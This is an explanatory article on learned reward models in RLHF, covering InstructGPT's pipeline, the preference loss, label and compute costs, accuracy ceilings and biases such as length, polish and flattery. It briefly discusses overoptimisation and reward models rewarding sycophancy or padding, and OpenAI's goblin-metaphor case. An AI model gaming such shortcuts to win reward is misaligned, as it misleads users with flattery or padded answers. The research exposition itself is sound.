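# The drawbacks of learned reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

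## What is a reward model, and why does RLHF train one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some output, receives a numerical score for it (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. The rules of a video game can supply the reward, but for a request such as "write a kind rejection letter" it has to come from someone's opinion. RLHF replaces most of those opinions with predictions from a second model, the reward model, which learns from a sample of human preferences to score any response. The language model being trained is called the policy, which here means the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

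The historical example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, treats InstructGPT's three-stage recipe as the canonical one.

### Why people do not score every response

Researchers argued for learned rewards before using them on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players, which needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Having a person judge all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive", so they showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. People contributed between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the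 system did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended the idea to text, arguing that the reward for such tasks can be learned only by asking people.

RLHF trains a reward model so that people don't have to judge every response a policy generates during training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 responses in batches of 512. If a labeller needed one minute per response, one run would take about 4,300 hours of labelling, or a little over 100 hours from each of the 40 or so contractors OpenAI hired. Training would also stop 500 times, for about 13 minutes each, while the contractors caught up. That would be slow and costly but possible. However, a second run, with a larger model or a different setting, would generate different responses and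 need another 256,000 judgements. A reward model can score the responses from both runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained one and used it for policies of three sizes.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which produced the SFT model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct response. It is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

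So in the second stage, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Most of the responses came from supervised models, and some came from policies that had already been through the third stage. The reward model trained on these pairs was a GPT-3 with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). OpenAI replaced its output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number.

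The third stage is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy starts as a copy of a supervised model and answers prompts from a third set of about 31,000, which has no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO uses the scores to adjust the policy. These answers are on-policy, meaning that the current policy produced them.

The reward model learns mostly from human labels on responses from supervised models, but it then scores responses from a model that changes with every batch. Developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, then train a new reward model and a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues describe this process, though most of their comparisons still came from the supervised models.

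The method worked well enough that others in the field followed it. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### How choices become scores

A labeller's choice carries very little information: this response, not that one. To get from such choices to a numerical score, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It holds that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

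$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response, *y_l* the other response, and *r* the reward model's score. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

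$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with a natural logarithm, and the full loss is the average over all pairs. Take two responses with scores of 3.2 and 2.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted preference for the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the labeller did choose the first, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose the second, to which the model gave only 27%, the loss is 1.31.

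| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the labeller chose it | Loss if the labeller chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A large difference between two responses' scores lowers the average loss only if labellers mostly agree on which response is better. If they split 73 to 27 over a kind of pair, the loss is lowest when the score difference is about 1, and a larger difference raises it. The score difference therefore reflects how reliably people pick one response over another, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. A trivial flaw that every labeller notices can produce a larger difference than a serious flaw that only a third of them notice.

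Real labellers also make mistakes on easy cases, but the plain formula predicts a preference that approaches 100% as the gap between the two rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the prediction at 95%. The InstructGPT loss has no such allowance. Ouyang and colleagues had a different problem, because a response ranked among nine appears in as many as eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

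Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the formula uses nothing else. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 73% and the loss at 0.31. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4 on one question and 2 on another is therefore not evidence that the first question got the better answer.

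For *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. The responses that people had rejected in Arena Human Preference scored 12.08 on average, while the responses that people had chosen in HH-RLHF scored −4.23. These averages do not show that the rejected responses were better than the chosen ones, and Chang and colleagues warn against using them to rank the datasets.

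The missing zero point is mostly harmless for the policy, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which one is best. Developers still tend to set a zero for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. The size of the unit, however, is not arbitrary. Doubling every score would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one, which would no longer fit the preference data.

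### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model fixed, the third stage looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol in front of the bracket denotes an average over prompts *x* from the dataset and responses *y* generated by the policy *π*. The first term inside the bracket is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for departing from the SFT model. It compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the SFT model, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the SFT model would rarely give. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, here the SFT model. The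 coefficient *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

InstructGPT used a penalty coefficient of 0.02. Even a coefficient this small can produce a substantial penalty, because the probability ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the policy makes each about 28% more likely than the SFT model did. The logarithm of the response's ratio is then about 50 and the penalty is about 1, enough to cancel the whole score advantage of a response that people would prefer to another 73% of the time.

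Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here. Ouyang and colleagues later described the penalty as a guard against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still brings better answers. In their main models, they also added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, because performance slipped on several public benchmarks without it.

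PPO is the procedure that trains the policy toward this objective. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A single score for a response of several hundred tokens gives little guidance about which tokens helped, so PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict at each token what reward the response will end up with. PPO then makes tokens more likely when the reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. It also limits how far the policy moves on each batch. In InstructGPT, an update gained nothing from moving a token's probability more than 20% from what it was when the policy generated the batch. The KL penalty separately limits the policy's total distance from the SFT model.

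The value model is easy to confuse with the reward model, especially since both projects initialised it as a copy of the reward model. The reward model scores the finished response, and PPO uses that score as the reward. The value model predicts the score from an unfinished response and continues to be trained throughout PPO.

### Where learned reward models are still in use

InstructGPT was trained in a single pipeline centred on a reward model. The RLHF Book describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a check such as a known answer or a passing test computes the reward. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum2, a model from May 2026, trained no reward model because a program can check the answer to every training prompt.

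Most general-purpose assistants also have to handle requests that no program can check, and developers still use learned rewards for these. Chang and colleagues used RLHF as the last of eight stages, with a publicly available reward model, to improve open-ended answers. They chose RLHF over direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so that the reward model would score the policy's own responses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) uses a reward model trained only on human preferences, alongside AI judges and verifiable rewards, for helpfulness, safety and style.

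The form of reward models has also been changing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and its successor *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both use a generative reward model, a language model that generates its verdict as text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses one, trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

All these designs put a learned reward model between people's judgements and the policy, which has four drawbacks. Developers must build this additional model from preference data and run it throughout training. Its scores only approximate human judgement. It has often been smaller than the policy whose answers it scores. It also loses accuracy as training changes the policy, because the policy's responses become less like those the reward model learned from.

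## What does a separate reward model cost to build and run?

A developer who trains a separate reward model pays for the preference labels, the training run that fits the model to them, the hardware that scores responses during reinforcement learning, and the engineering of a longer pipeline. Labels written by people usually cost far more than the computing. Computing costs are modest for a reward model that outputs a single number but much higher for one that writes out its reasoning.

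### What human labels cost

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank responses because this produces comparisons faster. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, whereas judging 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72 responses. The roughly 33,000 rankings therefore gave between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap so much that they provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons. In 2023 Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models.

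Few prices for human feedback are public, and they differ by more than a factor of ten. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic paid them at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each, and the paper uses the lower figure, which covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Some of the labellers were authors who worked unpaid, so a company that had to hire everyone might pay more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2 to $5 per comparison as a rule of thumb. That price covers three annotators, so each judgement costs about $0.67 to $1.67, which is close to the Anthropic figure.

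At these prices, the comparisons for Llama 2 would cost $142,000 at the bottom of the range, $1.8 million at $1.30 each, and $7.1 million at the top. Time is also a constraint. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. At that rate, they would need more than nine years to label as many pairs as Meta collected.

Harder prompts also need better-qualified labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples, much smaller than Llama 2's. Three to five people judged each sample, and each wrote a short justification. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. More than 6,400 people took part. Even at $1.30 per judgement, which is surely too low for specialists, the labels would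 cost between $158,000 and $263,000.

Developers can't save much by training on a very small dataset. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and using them to train a policy barely improved it. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same final result as one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better result.

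The threshold of 2,000 comparisons can vary with the labels and the starting model. To save money, Gao and colleagues took their labels from a larger reward model, which always preferred the response it scored higher. Human labellers disagree with each other and make mistakes, so the threshold would probably be higher with their labels. On the other hand, the experiments started from GPT-3 models, and a stronger starting model might need fewer comparisons. At $1.30 each, 2,000 comparisons cost only $2,600. Most of the money goes on getting well past the threshold. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons to train the reward models in their main experiments, which would cost $117,000 at the same price.

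Most of this expense comes from learning from preferences, whether or not there is a separate reward model. DPO needs preference pairs too. Banerjee and colleagues trained their models with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and found that a small human dataset of between 76 and 769 samples from HelpSteer3 made them barely more helpful.

### Whether AI-written labels make the cost small

A language model can compare two responses for a cent or two. To test whether this makes human labels unnecessary, Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts of money on human labels and language model labels.

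For the AI data, a model with eight billion parameters made up a conversation and wrote two candidate replies to its last turn. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then judged 32 times which reply was better, with the order shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label. Each sample cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, compared with an assumed $1.30 for a human one. Judging accounted for nearly all of the AI cost, including $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on helpfulness.

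Banerjee and colleagues then trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters (from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families) on either human or AI data. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its response to a reference response. At equal cost, human data never produced a higher win rate than AI data. With AI data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Further spending brought little improvement and could even lower the win rate. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the spending on AI data reached $1,000.

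Human data improved the models slowly, but the gains continued as more was added. With 10,000 samples from HelpSteer3, which cost $13,000, human data overtook the best AI result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data did not catch up with AI data for any of the three models within the budgets tested. Llama's best win rate there was 59% with human data and 72% with AI data. AI labels therefore saved more than $12,000 per model, and their best results were worse only on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen.

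This result should be treated with some caution because the human and AI datasets contained different prompts and responses as well as different labels, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labels. The judge that decided the win rates was also a language model, and it might favour the same kinds of responses as the model that labelled the AI data. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. But the experiment did not train a reward model. A reward model has to keep giving sensible scores while a policy trains against them, which is harder than supplying a fixed set of pairs for DPO.

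Liu and colleagues did train reward models, and their results are less favorable to AI labels. They started with a reward model trained on a carefully chosen seed dataset and added pairs from a pool of public data. The average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points, which may be noise, when language models selected which new pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people did.

However, the human annotators had a lot of help. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain. Adding search engines and AI assistants, under a strict protocol that left the final judgement to the annotator, raised the gain to 3.2 points. The best labels came from people who used AI to check facts and run code, so treating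 human and AI labels as alternatives is a bit misleading.

A plausible explanation for why AI labels did so well in one study and so badly in the other is that the models started from different places. Banerjee and colleagues began with models that had no training on preferences, so cheap labels were good enough to produce easy gains. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model that had already made those gains. On that reading, AI labels are excellent value for the first part of the improvement but poor value after that. Judges have also become stronger since 2025, which may have moved the point where the gains run out.

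Developers can also use a few human labels to improve many AI ones. Liu and colleagues showed their AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled, then measured how often different labelling methods agreed with verified human labels. AI judges working alone agreed on 75% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and the similar examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. People without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. The annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels, which probably raised the scores of methods that combine human and AI judgement. Of the 26 million pairs in the final training set, fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification.

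Using AI to write some of the labels reduces the cost but doesn't make it trivial. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting 50 cents for a human label and 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples. At those prices, $50,000 split evenly buys 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels, so people write 9% of the labels. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest AI judges available.

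### Training the reward model

Training the reward model is cheap compared with the labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for both stages of RLHF, using models with seven billion parameters on one machine with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs.

| Task | Training the reward model | Training the policy with PPO | Reward model's share of the total |
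|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.5 hours | 26.1 hours | 20% |
| Dialogue | 4.0 hours | 22.3 hours | 15% |

These times are for a reward model that Yang and colleagues modified to resist irrelevant cues such as length. A standard reward model took 6.2 hours on the mathematics task, so the modification added little to the total. The dialogue run used 32 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost $96, about as much as 74 human comparisons at $1.30 each.

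InstructGPT's reward model processed all the pairs of responses to one prompt together to reduce overfitting. This also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once instead of once for every pair that included it.

Other designs take much more compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, found that reported training compute ranged from a few GPU-hours to several thousand. The runs at the low end mostly used small datasets or adjusted only a small fraction of the parameters. Those at the high end included reward models trained with reinforcement learning, which requires repeatedly generating and scoring text, much as in training a policy. Many papers give no separate figure for the reward model, so the typical amount is unknown.

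Automatic labeling can also replace human work with computation. For reward models that score each step of a math solution, developers often label the steps by having a model try many continuations from each one. For one such model, HRM, the survey reports about 2,457 GPU-hours for generating the training data and about 120 for training on it.

A developer can also use a public reward model and pay only to run it. Liu and colleagues released eight, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Amazon's Rufus-Air relied on a public reward model. But public reward models are trained on labels for other models' responses, which may not resemble those of the developer's own policy.

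### Running it during reinforcement learning

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reference model for the KL penalty, and the reward model. They use different amounts of memory because PPO trains only the first two.

Suppose each model has seven billion parameters. A frozen model needs memory only for its parameters, which take 2 bytes each in a common 16-bit format, or 14 GB in total. A model in training usually needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the working copy, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameter), 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for running averages of past gradients.

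Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, doesn't use a value model to predict the reward. Instead, it generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

| Model | Memory with PPO | Memory with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model (trained) | 112 GB | none |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
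| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| **Total** | **252 GB** | **140 GB** |
| **Reward model's share** | **5.6%** | **10%** |

The reward model takes up a larger share of the memory with GRPO only because the total is smaller. On GPUs with 96 GB each, the PPO setup needs at least three and the GRPO setup at least two, and removing the reward model would not reduce either number. (These figures leave out the temporary memory that all the models use while they process text, which can be considerable for long responses.) Of the four models PPO uses, the value model needs more memory than the reward model, and PPO needs a value model even when a program computes the reward.

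A reward model can, however, make the value model larger. If the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, as it did in InstructGPT, they are the same size. Suppose a developer pairs the same policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The frozen reward model takes only 140 GB, but a value model copied from it takes 1,120 GB, and the total rises from 252 GB to 1,386 GB. Initialising the value model from the smaller SFT model would reduce the total to 378 GB.

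The effect was the opposite for InstructGPT, because its reward model had only six billion parameters, which kept the value model equally small. With the 175-billion-parameter policy, the four models would need about 3,260 GB at the byte counts assumed here, compared with 6,300 GB if the reward and value models had been as large as the policy.

Yang and colleagues also trained reward models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, which took 0.8 and 26.5 hours. The larger model's time isn't directly comparable with the others. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model needs 1,152 GB, but a machine with eight H20s has only 768 GB, so the run must have used either more hardware or a method that saves memory.

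Besides taking up memory, the reward model has to process every response. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. If all four models are the same size and PPO trains once on each response, scoring takes about 10% of the arithmetic. With GRPO, it takes about 17%. Its share of the running time is probably smaller, because the policy has to write its response one token at a time, while the reward model can read the whole response at once.

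Scoring takes longer when the reward model writes its verdict as text. In the survey's comparison with the smallest gap, an ordinary reward model scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and a generative one took 92.5. At those speeds, scoring the 256,000 responses in a run the size of InstructGPT's would take 80 minutes with the ordinary model and 6.6 hours with the generative one. The gap widens when the generative model writes out long reasoning before its verdict. RM-R1, which does this, wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens per judgement on two benchmarks, while a model that gave only a verdict wrote one. If the policy's responses are 200 tokens long, a reward model like RM-R1 writes around five times as much text as the policy, and judging becomes the slowest part of training.

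Developers can limit this by scoring the clear cases with a reward model that needs little compute and sending only the doubtful ones to a generative model, as the survey suggests. They then have to run two reward models and need a rule for choosing between them.

### The engineering of a longer pipeline

Finally, a separate reward model adds engineering work, which is harder to quantify than the other demands. The model needs its own dataset, training run and tests, and during reinforcement learning it must exchange data with the policy on every batch. According to the survey, this coordination can slow training even when the reward model is small, since one model may sit idle while it waits for another. Yang and colleagues, for instance, placed the reward model on the same GPUs as the value model, and the policy on the same GPUs as the reference model. Such arrangements save hardware, but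 engineers have to design them and fix them when they fail.

Developers may also have to keep collecting new labels and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason, it said it avoided a neural reward model partly because retraining one would take extra resources and using one would complicate the pipeline.

A flaw in a reward model can stay hidden until the policy has trained for hours. When Yang and colleagues tested InfoRM, an earlier design for a robust reward model, on mathematics, the policy's accuracy collapsed during PPO. They traced the collapse to responses that broke off early or left out the box for the final answer, so the grading program could find no answer to check. A developer would then have to repair the reward model and repeat both stages, which takes about 33 hours per attempt on the hardware Yang and colleagues used.

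## How well does a reward model stand in for human judgement?

A reward model makes errors even before a policy trains against it. Some arise because labellers disagree, so the same pair of responses could have received either label. Others come from labels that most people would give but would change on reflection, perhaps because nobody checked the facts. The reward model can also learn to favour a feature, such as length, that often accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. Collecting more labels helps with disagreement, but doesn't correct a mistake that most labellers share.

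Developers usually measure a reward model by its static accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred response on a fixed test set. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible on that test set.

### How much accuracy disagreement allows

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs, according to Ouyang and colleagues. To see what this implies for a reward model, suppose that every pair has a majority view, meaning the choice most labellers would make. Suppose also that each labeller gives the majority view with the same probability *p* on every pair, and that labellers decide independently. Two labellers agree when both give the majority view or both give the opposite one, so

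$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

and *p* is about 0.84. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match a single labeller's choice only 84% of the time. The other 16% would count as errors, although the model would have nothing left to learn about what the majority thinks.

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Under the same assumptions, a reward model with 72.4% accuracy gives the majority view on about 83% of pairs, almost exactly as often as a single labeller does.

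The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is unrealistic, and it probably makes the ceiling look too high. At the opposite extreme, labellers would always agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would still give 72.6% agreement overall. Random choices can't be predicted, so the best possible accuracy would also be about 72.6%, and InstructGPT's reward model would already have reached it. If labellers decide independently, the true ceiling lies somewhere between 72.6% and 84%.

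Independence is doubtful too. Ouyang and colleagues trained their labellers, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Common guidance makes people agree more, whether or not it leads them to better answers. (Oddly, a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed more often than the main group, 77.3% of the time.)

Some pairs of responses are harder to judge than others. When Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, it asked labellers to rate how much better the preferred response was. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict, and measured accuracy separately for each rating. The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness data and the safety model's accuracy on safety data.

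| How much better the labeller found the preferred response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Near ties pull the average accuracy down to 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, but choosing wrongly between two almost equal responses does little harm. The 80.7% accuracy on pairs where the labeller saw a large difference is more worrying, because it means the helpfulness model got about one in five of them wrong. These figures are old, but the pattern is a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure that mixes clear cases with near ties.

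The minority's labels often reflect real disagreement, although the calculation so far has treated them as noise. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, point out that people differ systematically over values and over how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. They cite an agreement rate of only about 63% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which would put the ceiling at 75% or lower. Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer a blunt answer and the other 40 find it hurtful. Score differences reflect only how often people prefer a response, so the blunt answer gets the same lead as it would if the 40 didn't mind at all.

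*Diffusion Reward Models* presents an alternative that produces a range of possible scores for each response. The scores form more separate clusters as annotators disagree more, which helps developers spot doubtful cases. But reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so a developer has to choose how to get it, such as by taking the average or a cautious low estimate. That choice determines how much weight the 40 people's preferences get, and no amount of preference data can show which option is right.

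### Labels that people would not stand by

Labellers can also agree and still give labels that don't reflect what the developer or the user wants. When training InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful, because the alternative required difficult design decisions. In the final evaluations they had labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would have learned the wrong priorities for harmful requests.

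The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. For a time they judged whether each response was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the responses.

Label quality also depends on annotators' time and tools. Liu and colleagues got far more useful labels from annotators who could use search engines and AI assistants, probably because people without tools reward answers that look right. They can then prefer a confident false statement to a hedged true one, and the label accurately records that preference.

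Flattery causes a similar problem. Earlier research, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which response people prefer. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan may enjoy praise more than criticism, but would surely want to hear about a fatal flaw before investing. If they label the praise as the better response, a reward model that scores it higher has predicted the label correctly. Making the model more accurate would only make it favour flattery more reliably, so the remedy has to start with the labelling instructions and the choice of labellers.

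Comparisons between two responses also can't capture problems that appear only across many conversations. For example, a labeller who sees a joke once may like it, even though users will tire of it if they see it every day.

### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

A reward model can also misjudge responses when the labels are correct. In preference data, chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, partly because thorough answers are often good. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time. A reward model with no other information about the two responses would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to a 60% preference. That is a sensible guess on average, but a response full of padding gets the same bonus.

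Researchers have identified many such shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers several, including length, bullet points where prose would work better, unnecessary jargon, and agreement with the user's opinions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraph breaks.

Showing that high-scoring responses are long doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, since the long ones may really be better. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, gets around this problem by changing content and style separately. One of the two responses contains a deliberately inserted error, and the test varies which response looks more polished, meaning longer and more heavily formatted. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, a reward model does well only if it puts substance ahead of style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026)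 reports these accuracies for models from Skywork, the group behind the reward models of Liu and colleagues:

| Reward model | Correct response more polished | Same style | Flawed response more polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
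| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

When the flawed response was more polished, the older 27-billion-parameter model in the first row picked it more often than the correct one. The model in the last row, trained on a set of 40 million pairs, lost only four points between the easiest and hardest conditions. Better data and a better starting model can therefore nearly remove this bias, at least on this benchmark. RM-Bench was already public when Skywork built the newer series, which might make those models look somewhat better than they are.

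Removing the bias from an existing design is harder. *Patterning in Practice* alters the training data of a nine-billion-parameter reward model to weaken its reliance on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% when the flawed response was more polished, but fell from 87.6% to 82.0% when the correct response was more polished. When the styles were equal, accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%, which suggests that the reward model relied less on polish but was not much better at finding errors.

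Correcting for length is awkward because people sometimes do want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weaken the link between length and score, one that balances the lengths in the data and one that predicts length separately from quality. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The paper also argues that correcting for length alone can push training towards other shortcuts, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

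Another way to test for these biases is to use real votes, which avoids the need to write artificial errors. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects cases from Arena Human Preference in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will get these cases wrong.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Some learned preferences are so odd that nobody would think to test for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language.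 This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word almost 80 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI concluded that it had "unknowingly" given especially high rewards to creature metaphors. It does not specify whether a learned reward model, a prompted language model or some other method computed this reward, so the finding may not apply to reward models trained on human preferences. It also does not report how much higher the scores were. The outputs that mentioned these creatures may also have been more playful in general, which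 is what the reward was supposed to encourage.

Still, the case shows how a small preference in a reward can go unnoticed. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A labeller comparing two answers might well choose the one with the goblin, and a test of static accuracy would then count the reward model's preference for it as correct.

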